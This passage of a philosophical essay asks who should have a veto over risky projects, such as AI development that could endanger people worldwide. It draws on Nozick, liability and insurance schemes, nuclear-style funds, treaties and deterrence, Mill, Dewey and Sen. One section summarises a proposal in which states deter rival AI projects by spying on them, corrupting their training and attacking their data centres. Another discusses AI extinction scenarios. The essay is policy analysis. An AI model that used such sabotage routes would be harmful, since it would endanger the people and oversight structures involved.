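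If the company's warnings frighten the nurse but the disaster never happens, she, like the man whose arm stays intact, gets nothing under a rule that compensates only injuries. But fear is a weak basis for a veto because it depends on what people know, and a company that hid the danger would frighten nobody. Nozick suspects that people who grew up surrounded by such dangers might learn to tolerate them, in which case fear would not be a very deep reason to forbid anything.

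No payment can make good some injuries, such as death. Nozick points out that if the law allowed such injuries only with full compensation, it would in effect forbid them, since nobody could pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* interprets the rights in this chapter as claims under a liability rule that become as strong as claims under a property rule when proper compensation is impossible or very difficult. The nurse therefore has a veto over someone who plans to kill her, but whether she has one over a company that might kill her depends on how the theory treats risk.

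Nozick does not want to forbid everything that lacks prior consent. People would then risk punishment for honest accidents, and sometimes a builder cannot find out in advance whom the project will hurt. He considers three rules for risky activities:

- forbid the activity, even if it turns out to harm nobody;
- allow it if the builder compensates the people it actually harms;
- allow it if the builder compensates everyone exposed to the risk.

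Paying everyone exposed to a risk would be fairer than letting people impose ordinary risks on each other without compensation, but calculating and delivering the payments would be enormously expensive. If a project's expected harm is $100 million, spread evenly over eight billion people, each should receive a little over one cent.

Paying only the people a project harms is much cheaper to run, but it does nothing for those who die. Nozick suggests a partial remedy in which people could sell the right to any compensation their estates would receive if a risk killed them, and so enjoy some of the money while alive. This could work for factory explosions, but nobody would buy the nurse's claim against a company for causing human extinction, because no buyer would survive to collect.

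### When the public owes the builder

The chapter then turns to uninsured people who could not pay for harm they might cause. Letting them go ahead exposes others to harm that may go uncompensated, but stopping them restricts some people who would never have harmed anyone. Someone with epilepsy, for example, might drive for a lifetime without an accident. Nozick would let the public forbid that person to drive, but those who gain safety from the ban must compensate the driver for the disadvantage it causes, perhaps by paying for taxis. He calls this the principle of compensation.

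Calabresi and Melamed propose a similar rule for pollution, under which neighbours may stop a polluter if they compensate him. They imagine a factory that employs poor workers and pollutes a rich part of town by burning cheap coal. If the homeowners can insist on better coal but have to pay for it, they get clean air and the workers keep their jobs.

Nozick limits this rule to people whom a ban leaves worse off than is normal. Without that limit, outsiders might have to find billions of dollars before they could stop a dangerous project. Someone forbidden to drive is at a real disadvantage, because nearly everyone drives. But a factory's neighbours owe nothing to a manufacturer who has to give up a dangerous process if he has other profitable ones. By the same reasoning, an AI company that could make a living from safer products would have no claim to compensation if the public banned its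 most dangerous model.

### A libertarian's objections

Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that this compromise fails. Warren is a Stanford philosopher who sides with the anarchists Nozick was trying to answer. One objection is that if people may use force against any activity that frightens them, they can justify almost any restriction. The scheme even allows force against procedures whose risks are unknown. This matters for anyone who hopes to base a veto over AI on Nozick's argument, because nobody knows how dangerous AI is and many harmless inventions have frightened people.

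Warren also objects that compensation without consent needs a "just price". In a market, the two sides can settle on a price because either can walk away. When one side has no right to refuse, someone else has to set the price, and Warren doubts that libertarians can accept any theory of how to set it. The recipient might say that the payment is too small and still have to put up with the interference.

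According to Warren, rights as a result stop being boundaries and become one more item in a cost-benefit calculation. This is a serious problem for the view that builders may proceed and pay. If rights are boundaries, a company that injures the nurse has wronged her even if it compensates her in full, because compensation remedies the wrong without making the injury permissible.

Robert Paul Wolff, a left-wing anarchist whom Warren quotes, thought that banning every boundary crossing without consent would leave everyone unable to act. Warren tries to avoid this problem by letting people defend themselves against aggressive actions, without setting a threshold of probability. An armed robber who tries to enter a house is acting aggressively, but a group of known robbers who meet for pizza is not, even though their meeting makes a robbery more likely.

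But almost none of the disputed projects involve aggression. A laboratory that handles a dangerous virus carelessly is not attacking anyone. Warren concedes in a footnote that the test would not obviously cover drunk driving or "dangerous science experiments". An exception for imminent catastrophe might help, and Warren thinks it would be acceptable to kill a mad scientist to save the world. But believers in natural rights disagree about such exceptions, and a project with a small chance of causing disaster years from now does not pose an imminent threat.

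### When the damage exceeds what the builder owns

Suppose a firm worth $1 billion runs a project that has a 1 percent chance of doing $10 billion of damage to other people. Those people's expected loss is $100 million. The firm cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected loss from liability is 1 percent of $1 billion, or $10 million.

Suppose that a $30 million safety system would remove the danger. It would prevent $100 million in expected harm to other people but save the firm only $10 million in expected liability, so a firm that cared only about its profits would not buy it. Liability still gives the firm some incentive to be careful, but only a tenth of what it would have if it expected to pay for all the harm.

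Kierans and colleagues write that the worst accidents in both nuclear power and AI could cost more than any industry could pay. They add that AI companies disclose so little about their testing that it is hard to establish who is liable after an accident. The European Union planned an AI liability directive but abandoned it in early 2025.

In the extreme case of human extinction, nobody would be left to sue or to hear the claim, so the firm's expected liability for that outcome is zero however likely it is. A firm with a 1 percent chance of destroying a city would therefore have a greater expected liability than a firm with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone.

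### Insurance, punitive damages and a shared fund

The simplest reply from supporters of liability is compulsory insurance. If the firm had to insure itself for the full $10 billion, a fair premium would be about $100 million, the same as the expected harm to other people. The firm would then spend $30 million on the safety system to avoid paying the premium. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the project, and it would know more about the danger than most outsiders could.

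But insurers set premiums from experience, and they have no experience of AI catastrophes. Anthropic has also warned investors that such catastrophes may be too large for insurers to cover. If no insurer will write the policy, compulsory insurance becomes a ban, and the insurers hold the veto. They would be an odd choice to protect the public, since they answer to their shareholders. They would also have no financial reason to charge for the risk of extinction, because they would never have to pay a claim for it.

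Punitive damages are extra payments that a court orders on top of compensation. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed them for near misses, meaning accidents that do limited harm but could easily have been catastrophic. The company would pay for the harm it did and for the much larger risk it took. An advantage is that the company pays while it still exists and people are alive to sue it.

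In the example above, liability leaves out $90 million of the expected harm. Suppose the project also has a 10 percent chance of a smaller accident that does $20 million of damage and reveals the same flaw. If the court added $900 million in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the firm's expected payments would rise by 10 percent of that amount, which is the missing $90 million. The firm has $1 billion, so it could just afford the total bill of $920 million.

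The calculation depends heavily on its assumptions, however. If the smaller accident had only a 5 percent chance of happening, the punitive damages would have to be $1.8 billion, and the firm would again be unable to pay. If the catastrophe came first, there would be no smaller accident to punish. A jury would also need to know the probability of something that has never happened. An award of $900 million would be 45 times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional.

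The longest practical experience with this approach comes from nuclear power. In 1957 the United States passed the Price-Anderson Act, which guarantees that money will be available after a reactor accident but limits how much the industry has to pay. Under the figures in force since 2024, the operator of each large reactor must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's roughly 95 large reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. Together, the insurance and contributions cap the industry's liability at about $16 billion.

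The fund partly solves the problem because victims can collect far more than a single bankrupt operator could pay. It also gives each operator a stake in the safety of the others. Kierans and colleagues suggest a similar bargain for AI developers, who would accept federal certification and thoroughly document their safety work in return for a limit on their liability.

As they acknowledge, though, a cap on liability does not limit the damage an accident can do. At an illustrative $1 million per life, $16 billion would cover 16,000 deaths. Damage above the cap costs the industry nothing unless Congress decides otherwise, so the cap weakens the incentive that liability is supposed to provide. The Act also does not let builders proceed without permission. A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that can refuse, before it can operate a commercial reactor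 and join the fund.

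## The view that the public decides through government

On this view, the company in California would need permission from the public rather than from the nurse in Nairobi. A legislature, or an agency acting under its laws, would allow the project, forbid it or set conditions, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for reactors.

### The case for deciding by law

Deciding by law avoids the main problem with individual vetoes, which is that one stubborn person can hold out against everybody else. A law can also stop a project before it hurts anyone, whereas courts usually award damages afterwards.

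A law binds a company's rivals too. Suppose three companies would each like to spend another year testing their next model, but each expects to lose its customers if it waits alone. All three will release early. If a law makes them all wait, each can spend the year testing without losing customers to the others.

If a ban turns out to be a mistake, voters can also elect people who will repeal it, but no legislature can undo its permission after a project has killed everyone. A government that wants to keep its options open therefore has a reason to begin with a ban, although a ban also does irreversible harm if patients die waiting for a cure it delayed.

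*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) summarises three of the explanations philosophers give for why people should accept a public decision they disagree with. Thomas Christiano argues that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise, and that a vote does this. Hélène Landemore argues that a varied group of people who deliberate together will make better decisions than individual experts. Joseph Raz argues that an authority is legitimate if following its orders helps people do what they already have reason to do. Raz's account could justify an unelected safety agency with a good record, but no agency can have a record on disasters that have never happened. Christiano's argument is the most useful here because it holds even when the voters turn out to be wrong, but it offers little to a nurse who has no vote.

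### Yudkowsky's argument for lawful force

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for years that AI much smarter than people would probably kill everyone. In an April 2026 essay, written after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, he argued that only law could stop AI from doing so.

He admits that laws rest on force, but in a well-run country, people know who may use force against them and how to avoid it. Someone who pays their taxes need not worry that the tax office will send the police. Even under an unjust law, people can learn the rules and stay out of trouble, which they cannot do if any stranger might attack them for private reasons.

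In his view, who should decide about a product depends on whom it endangers. If it endangers only customers who understand the risk, they can settle the matter with the company. Cigarette smoke harms bystanders, so cities and countries can make different rules and people can choose where to live. A product that could kill people on the other side of the planet is a matter for treaties. By this reasoning, Californians should not decide the nurse's case alone.

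Yudkowsky expects little from a ban on superhuman AI in one country, because he believes an AI running in an Icelandic data centre could kill Californians as easily as one running in California. He also thinks that if the head of Google DeepMind refused to continue, Google would replace him, and that if Google gave up, its researchers would move to other companies. He wants governments to gather the specialised chips that AI needs into a limited number of data centres under international supervision.

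Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller can still accept that a worldwide hazard needs worldwide rules. But such rules may not work. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that a ban could drive development into secrecy or to other countries, and that lawmakers would struggle to define what they were banning.

### Why private violence is not a veto

Yudkowsky's main argument against attacking AI companies and their staff is that it would not save anyone, because other people would take over the work. He says that even shutting down 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of humanity, since everyone would still die, only slightly later. He adds that people reasonably fear unpredictable violence, so an attack turns them against the attacker's cause.

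This argument would fail if an attack could work, for example against a project that depended on a single laboratory. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the blogger thezvi takes the firmer position that violence would be immoral even if it worked.

This view still allows a bystander to use force to protect the sleeper in the Russian roulette example, because the shooter is about to pull the trigger, the bystander has no time to call for help, and knocking the gun away can end the danger. Someone who fears what an AI company may do in a few years, however, has time to vote, protest or sue. Attacking the company's chief executive would hurt a person without removing the danger.

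Violence is not a form of veto either, because nobody has authorised the attacker to refuse permission on the public's behalf. If one frightened person could settle the question by force, people on the other side could too. thezvi quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who said an investor had called for violence against him.

### Thompson's argument from power

A harsher argument for government control came out of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military use of its AI. Ben Thompson made it in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* in March 2026. Some of its steps predict what states will do, and others judge what they should do:

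- International law works only if somebody can enforce it, so in practice the strongest states decide. Thompson offers this as a description.
- Nuclear weapons limit what even the United States can do, because it can bomb Iran but not North Korea. This is also a description.
- AI may become as powerful as nuclear weapons. This is a forecast, which Thompson takes from Dario Amodei, who compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.
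- A company that controls such a technology and sets terms for the army is building a power that could rival the army's. This depends on the forecast.
- The government would have a strong incentive to destroy that company. This is a prediction.
- Anthropic must either leave decisions about use to Congress and the president or expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei. Thompson presents this as the choice facing the United States, which makes it partly a prediction and partly advice.
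- It "simply isn't tolerable" for the country to let an independent centre of power develop. This is a judgement, although it sounds like another prediction.

Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who has long called for government oversight of AI, objects that Thompson infers what people should accept from what powerful governments tend to do. A shopkeeper may correctly predict that a gang will burn down his shop unless he pays, but that doesn't mean he owes the gang money. If strength determined who had a claim, the nurse would have none against the company, and American voters would have none against their own army.

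Thompson also thinks elected officials should make these decisions, and he calls for new laws to deal with AI surveillance. But he says his main argument does not depend on a belief in democracy.

The economist Noah Smith supplies some of the missing justification in *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* (Noahpinion, 2026). If a private force can defeat the state, the state can no longer make laws, keep people safe or carry out the wishes of voters. Anyone who wants the public to decide therefore has a reason to stop a company from becoming stronger than the government. That reason does not justify every order a government gives to a company that is still much weaker.

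Smith quotes Dean Ball, who disagrees. Ball accepts that the army should probably not let a supplier dictate policy, and thinks it should have just cancelled the contract. He objects that the government threatened to ruin the company instead, and he calls American policymaking increasingly "unpredictable, thuggish, arbitrary, and capricious". If Ball is right, the government failed Yudkowsky's test, because a company could not have known in advance which rule to follow. Gruber (2026), who reads Thompson's article as a case against rule by corporations, also points out that Congress took no part in the affair.

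### Torenberg's bomb company

In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, Torenberg (2026) imagines that a private company built the atomic bomb. In mid-1945, President Truman is preparing to invade Japan, and his advisers expect millions of casualties. He gets a call from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who runs McBombalds, a company that sells fast food and weapons. The company has just tested a nuclear bomb and has two more ready.

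Truman wants to buy both bombs, but Oppenheimer will not let him drop them on cities. Oppenheimer offers a demonstration in an uninhabited place. He would also supply a bomb with a switch that disarms it near a population centre. The company would keep its own arsenal and the ability to turn the switch off.

Torenberg, who works for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, admits the right answer is not obvious. But he thinks people who object to government control must explain why someone else deserves the power. Torenberg writes that if Amodei is right about AI, the choice is "no longer whether to build such weapons" but whom to trust with them.

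However, McBombalds has already tested the bomb by the time Truman's telephone rings. Its staff wrote a memo about the danger of igniting the atmosphere, decided that the risk was acceptable and went ahead. The test exposed everyone on Earth to that risk, and nobody outside the company had a say. A veto for outsiders would apply to the decision to test, which the company made before the story starts.

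Thompson's argument has the same limit. His two options cover only who commands the technology, not whether anyone may build it, although he writes that the government would care about everything such a company may do. People can answer these two questions differently. A pacifist might want elected governments to control the world's nuclear weapons and still wish that nobody had built them. A voter might want AI companies to need a licence before they train a dangerous model, but leave them free not to sell it to the army.

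Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026) complains that people in the AI industry want everyone to stop asking whether to build the technology and ask only how. The article dismisses the idea that current AI could kill everyone, but insists that people could decide together not to permit any technology that might. That is still possible for AI, as it was not for Truman's two bombs, because companies keep training more capable models and governments can decide whether to allow the next one.

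### Democratic control and the right to refuse

Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, made the democratic argument that Thompson set aside. Even a simple rule against targeting civilians requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian, and Luckey thinks elected leaders, rather than company executives, should decide this.

Wiblin agrees that the army might reasonably drop a supplier that wants a say in such questions, but he denies that democracy obliges a company to do whatever the government asks. He cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which nearly twice as many Americans supported companies that restrict military use of their AI as said the military should use it however it wants.

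Wiblin also answers the charge that people who wanted government control of AI were hypocrites to side with Anthropic. A city can let its fire chief close streets for safety without letting the chief demand bribes to let people pass. He argues that a government that truly feared private superweapons would have proposed rules for the whole industry instead of punishing one company over a contract.

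This argument is a good defence of a company's right not to sell its product, but it does not give the company a right to build anything it likes, and Wiblin does not claim that it does. It also shows that a minister's order is not automatically a decision by the public.

The law professor Abiri (2026) makes a fuller case for public authority in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. Abiri credits Anthropic with resisting the Pentagon more forcefully than any major AI company had resisted any government, but argues that whether an army should use AI to choose bombing targets should not depend on one chief executive's courage. Abiri thinks legislatures, treaties and democratic publics should settle such questions, and argues that no democratic body has the authority to set AI's principles.

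There is some evidence that asking the public makes a difference. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI model. Only about half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social measures than one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri complains that Anthropic ignored the experiment in the much longer set of principles it published in January 2026.

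The experiment was still a consultation, since the company chose the question and could disregard the answer. It concerned how a model should behave rather than whether anyone should build it. But if the public has a right to help write an AI model's principles, it seems to have at least as good a claim to decide whether anyone should build a model that could kill people. The experiment also left out the nurse, because all the participants were American.

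### People who have no vote

Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population. Even if Congress approved the Californian project with the support of every American, 96 percent of the people exposed to a worldwide disaster would have had no vote. This is awkward for anyone who believes everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it.

American voters would partly protect the nurse without meaning to, because a project that killed everyone would kill them as well. She could rely on them much less if the danger fell mainly on other countries. Suppose a company's plan to cool the planet would give North America milder summers but dry out East Africa. American voters could democratically approve the plan and benefit from it, even though it would harm the nurse.

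Governments also use their powers for national ends. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI recounts in Persuasion that in 2026 the American government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, which led the company to disable them. The government had the power to stop a product, but people like the nurse had no part in the decision.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes another way to include foreigners. Companies would develop AI within a framework set by a government, and people from many countries would own shares in them. Shareholders would gain some influence and some of the profit. But shareholders usually vote in proportion to what they own, so the poorest people would have the least say over a danger they face as much as anyone.

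Children cannot vote either, although their parents usually can and have strong reasons to protect them. People not yet born depend entirely on others. They may inherit a project's damage or its benefits. An official who spoke for them would have to guess which mattered more, and they could not remove the official for guessing wrong.

### Treaties and vetoes for major powers

A treaty could give the nurse some representation, because Kenya's government could help to negotiate it. Governments might agree to one out of self-interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a model of competing states to show that a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is in a state's own interest if losing control of the technology would harm that state enough. Leaders act on how much harm they think it would do, and the paper argues that this perceived harm is rising.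 But a state that considers only its own interest has no reason to count harm to foreigners.

In late 2025 about 68,000 people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and a scientific consensus that it was safe. The statement did not specify which public. Miotti reports that more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have since called for binding limits, so some lawmakers in countries without a leading AI company want a say.

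The most detailed draft treaty would give them little. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation. It limits how much computation developers may use to train a model:

- up to 10²² operations, they need no approval;
- between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the training in writing, and either may refuse;
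- above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, the treaty forbids the training.

The United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge, which could act only if both agreed. Other countries could join its debates by invitation. Countries that stayed outside the treaty could not have the chips. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that it reflects who leads in AI and would keep decisions quick. They expect that the council may add members.

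Kenya would therefore have to obey the limits but could not stop the two powers from relaxing them. Together those powers govern about a fifth of humanity, and Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out. The nurse would benefit from the ban as long as both powers wanted it.

Giving each power a veto also makes the rules hard to tighten or loosen. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year. At that rate, a developer could stay within the limit and, after two years, build a model that would originally have needed nine times that much computation. The treaty would restrict research to prevent this. If the restrictions failed, the council would need to lower the limit, but either government could block the change. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower the limit in an emergency, but the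 lower limit would last only 30 days unless the council approved it.

Countries that sign a treaty must also decide what to do about those that refuse. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* (*Time*, 2023), Yudkowsky wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country outside the agreement. *Was Yudkowsky's "Destroy A Rogue Data Center" Comment a Call For Violence?* (Shapira, 2026) defends this as the normal enforcement of a treaty against a state that violates it. But a country that never signed the treaty hasn't violated it, so the states attacking it would have to appeal to self-defence. Its citizens would be outsiders to the treaty much as the nurse is an outsider to the company.

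### Deterrence as a veto

States can also block one another's projects without any agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that major powers will sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

A government would begin by spying on the rival project. It might then secretly corrupt the training, openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and finally bomb the building. A state that expects this has less reason to start the project. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position. They doubt that a voluntary moratorium would last, because armies want the same abilities that make AI dangerous.

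In their account, a state should expect to lose its project if any capable rival considers the risk unacceptable. Each of those rivals therefore has a practical veto, without a court or vote. But they would use it to protect themselves. A rival might tolerate a project that endangered only a third country, or destroy a safe one because it would make its owner too powerful.

Deterrence by sabotage could also lead to military escalation, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns. If developers learned to protect their projects from spies and hackers, their rivals could threaten them only with missiles. To reduce the danger, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear in advance what they would do at each stage, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. These measures would make the threats more predictable, as Yudkowsky wants force to be, but only states able to carry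 out the threats would have a veto. Kenya has no comparable means of stopping an American or Chinese project, so neither the nurse nor anyone she can vote for would have one.

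## Where personal choice ends and collective decision begins

All three views leave some choices to the individual. Nobody thinks the nurse in Nairobi should have a say in what a Californian eats for breakfast, and hardly anybody thinks a Californian may decide alone to run an experiment that could kill the nurse. Anyone who wants to give outsiders a veto has to say where between these cases it begins. If it covers too many choices, neighbours could forbid one another's clothes and religions.

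### Harm to oneself and harm to others

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill drew the best-known boundary in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society should not interfere with conduct that affects only the person concerned, or that affects other adults only with their consent. People may advise a heavy drinker, plead with him or avoid him, but may not force him to stop. Once his conduct damages other people's interests, society may consider whether to step in.

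One objection is that nobody lives in isolation. A drinker may hurt his family, set a bad example and end up living on charity. Mill admitted this, and answered by asking whether the man breaks a definite duty or hurts a definite person. If he drinks away money he owes, he deserves punishment for not paying his creditors, and he would deserve it just as much if he had invested the money prudently. A policeman may get drunk at home but not on duty. Mill thought society could bear the inconvenience of vaguer losses, such as the work a sober man might have done for the community, for the sake of freedom.

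A choice can also stop being a personal matter before it has harmed anyone. For Mill, "a definite risk of damage" removes a case from the province of liberty, so a man who fires into a crowd and misses cannot claim that the shot was his own business. It is less clear how Mill would have treated a danger whose probability nobody knows. The word "definite" suggests that a vague fear is not enough, and the danger from AI is much less definite than that from a policeman drunk on duty.

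Mill placed trade within society's jurisdiction because anyone who sells goods to the public affects other people's interests. He feared a public that claimed "a right to a veto" over how people spend their incomes, but he was thinking of people who resent their neighbours' expensive tastes. He wanted governments to leave most trade alone because free competition produces cheap, good products. By this reasoning, the company in California cannot defend its project as a private matter and has to show that everyone is better off if the public leaves it alone.

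Not every harm justifies interference. Mill thought people who lose a competitive examination have no right to protection from that kind of loss unless the winner used fraud or force. By this reasoning, a translator who loses work to a machine is harmed but has no veto over the machine. Häggström, who thinks people should approve such upheavals before companies cause them, would presumably disagree.

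### When a matter becomes public

The American philosopher John Dewey started from consequences instead of liberty. In *The public and its problems*, Dewey (1927) distinguished the people who take part in a transaction from those it affects indirectly. A conversation between two friends is private as long as its consequences stay mainly with them. If the friends are merchants planning to monopolize a market, their conversation is a public matter even if nobody overhears it. The people indirectly affected form what he called a public when the consequences are serious enough to need systematic control. Because they take no part in the transaction, they need officials to look after their interests.

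Dewey uses feuds as an example of how this happens. At one time, a man who suffered an injury had to get even by himself, and the quarrel was nobody else's business. But friends and relatives joined in on both sides, and the killing could last for generations. This gave the families involved a shared interest in ending such quarrels, so they set up ways to settle them.

Dewey offers a better answer to the objection that everything affects someone. Most effects on other people are small, but he considered some important because they reach far in space or time, keep recurring, or cannot be repaired. He did not assume that governments always handle such matters well. Private business can serve the community, and states have fought disastrous wars. He also denied that philosophers could fix the boundary once and for all. Communities have to find it by experiment, and it will vary with time and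 place.

Experiment works well for dangerous factory machines, but the public has to act on forecasts when a hazard is catastrophic. Dewey warned that people misjudge consequences as easily as they misjudge anything else.

Dewey's account of new technology also fits the nurse's position. Inventions change who can affect whom while political institutions stay the same, so a new public may exist for a long time without officials to act for it. The nurse and the other people the Californian project could kill are such a public.

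### Two readers and one book

If being offended counted as being affected, personal choice would shrink to almost nothing. The economist Amartya Sen formalized this problem in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). He showed that even a tiny amount of personal freedom can conflict with the Pareto principle, the rule that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should prefer it too.

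The standard example involves two people, called Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Either Prude reads the book, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

- Prude would most like nobody to read it. If somebody must, he would rather suffer through it himself than let Lewd enjoy it.
- Lewd would most like Prude to have to read it. Failing that, he wants to read it himself, and he thinks leaving it unread is the worst outcome.

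Write *P* for Prude reading the book, *L* for Lewd reading it and *N* for nobody reading it. Prude's order of preference is *N*, *P*, *L*, and Lewd's is *P*, *L*, *N*. Now give each man one protected choice, which is whether he reads the book himself or leaves it unread:

1. Prude chooses between *P* and *N*. He prefers *N*, so society must rank *N* above *P*.
2. Lewd chooses between *L* and *N*. He prefers *L*, so society must rank *L* above *N*.
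3. Both men prefer *P* to *L*, so by the Pareto principle society must rank *P* above *L*.

Society therefore ranks *P* above *L*, *L* above *N*, and *N* above *P*. This ranking is circular, so no outcome is best. If society respects both protected choices, Lewd gets the book, although both men would rather Prude had it. If it gives the book to Prude, it makes him read something he had a right to refuse.

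The theorem covers any rule that gives at least two people one protected choice each, follows the Pareto principle and has to work whatever people want. It does not show that such conflicts are common, and there are ways to resolve them. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd agrees not to, and both would be happier, though Lewd might want to check that Prude had read it. Sen suggested that freedom may ultimately depend on people learning to respect one another's personal choices.

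The circle arises because each man cares about what the other reads. If Prude cared only about his own reading, he would not mind whether Lewd read the book, so he would no longer prefer *P* to *L*. The third step would then fail. Lewd would read the book, and neither man would have a complaint.

Hillinger and Lapham tried to avoid the conflict by denying that liberalism favours free choice when one person's choice affects another's welfare. Sen (1971) replied that this would protect people's freedom only until somebody else minded, and called such a liberalism an "empty box". A veto that outsiders could use against anything they disliked would limit freedom in the same way.

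### Dislike and danger

Mill thought a person's attachment to an opinion deserves more weight than a stranger's offence at it, just as an owner's wish to keep a purse deserves more weight than a thief's wish to take it. He was especially scornful of a campaigner against alcohol who said the drink trade invaded his "social rights". If that were a good argument, Mill replied, everyone would have a right to perfect behaviour from everyone else.

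The nurse's complaint differs from Prude's because it concerns what happens to her own body. Prude's life doesn't change if Lewd reads the novel in secret, but the nurse is in the same danger whether or not she knows about the company's project. She can object to dying because of something Californians built without caring how they live.

The nurse's distance from California does not weaken her complaint. Mill disapproved of Mormon polygamy, but he would not let people thousands of miles away suppress it because it scandalized them, as long as the people living under it did not ask for help and were free to leave. The nurse is about as far away, but a worldwide disaster would affect her wherever she went.

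Many people have both complaints. Someone who fears that AI will kill her may also hate machine-made music. One way to separate the two is to imagine that the project is certain to be safe and see which objections remain. Some of these are still hard to classify. A man who believes it is wrong to dim the sun would object to climate engineering even if it hurt nobody. His objection resembles Prude's, but he cannot avoid the sky as Prude can avoid looking at Lewd's book. His objection is therefore more than meddling, although it is weaker than a complaint about being put in danger of death.

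### Who gets a say

An outsider's complaint about danger may not entitle them to take part in the decision. They would be entitled under the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it, and which many theorists of democracy accept in some form. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code, that what touches all similarly must be approved by all.

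Fung and Gray open with an example from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*. A billionaire in Texas uses an enormous gun to fire sulfur into the atmosphere and cool the planet. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms. Texas does not care and Washington hardly notices. Foreign governments have no peaceful way to influence a decision that matters greatly to their people, so they send spies, and one sends soldiers. Fung and Gray write that, under the all-affected principle, everyone in the world should have a say in the decision.

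The principle is hard to limit. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought it was probably the best available, but its implications troubled him. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that Latin Americans should take part in American elections because the results affected them so much. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, accepted that kind of conclusion. According to Fung and Gray, his position is that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that could possibly affect them.

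A rule that gives a vote to everyone possibly affected by a decision is hard to narrow to those actually affected. Suppose a country is voting on whether to dam a river, and farmers downstream in the next country will lose their water only if the dam is built. If only people affected by the result could vote, nobody would know whether the farmers qualified until the votes were counted, and the farmers' votes might change the result. Including everyone who might be affected solves this problem, but almost any decision might affect almost anyone.

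A worldwide electorate could still have limited powers. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, argued that in an ideal world anyone might have a vote, but that democracy should still limit what people vote on. Lewd's reading would presumably not be put to a vote. Other theorists discussed by Fung and Gray would count only a person's most important interests, or give people more influence the more a decision affects them. The nurse's interest in staying alive would qualify under any of these versions.

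The rival view is the all-subjected principle, which Bowman (2022) defines in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* as the rule that all and only the people relevantly subject to a decision should have a say in it. These are usually the people who have to obey a law. The principle fits existing elections much better, since a Californian must obey California's laws and the nurse need not.

But it overlooks her kind of complaint, because a company can kill her without giving her an order. It may not keep foreigners out of elections either, because a country that makes it a crime for anyone, anywhere, to forge its banknotes claims authority over people in Nairobi too. In a chapter of Bowman's volume, Goodin reports that defenders of the principle tend to back away when they learn how many new voters it would create. Goodin thinks electorates based on territory made sense when people mostly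 affected their neighbours, and make less sense now that they affect strangers on other continents.

Neither principle would give the nurse a veto, since even a worldwide vote could go against her. Some contributors to Fung and Gray's volume think that certain apparent failures of democracy are really violations of basic rights, and this may describe her case better. A vote would be an odd remedy for a man whose neighbour is shooting at him, because he wants the shooting to stop.

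### Four questions and six cases

Mill and Dewey give more help than the voting principles in deciding whether a choice is personal to begin with. Their arguments suggest four questions:

- Can other people avoid exposure? Mill left people free to do things that affect others only if the others choose.
- How severe is the possible harm, and could anyone reverse it? Dewey counted irreparable harm among the reasons for public control.
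- How likely is it? Mill wanted a definite risk, not just an imaginable one.
- Can the person or company responsible contain it? For Dewey, a transaction is private when its consequences stay with the people taking part.

If other people can easily avoid exposure, the choice is personal, and the harm's severity, likelihood and containment hardly matter. If they can't, a very severe harm can make the choice public at a lower probability, though nobody has found a convincing figure for how much lower. Containment mainly affects when the public has to decide, because it can correct a mistake afterward if the damage stays in one building but must decide in advance if the damage would spread.

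Calling a choice collective means the public may make rules for it, from a warning label to a ban.

| Activity | Can others avoid exposure? | Worst likely form of harm to others | How likely is it? | Can those responsible contain it? | Whose decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skydiving | Nearly always | Injury or death on the ground | Very unlikely | Yes, by choosing where to jump | Personal |
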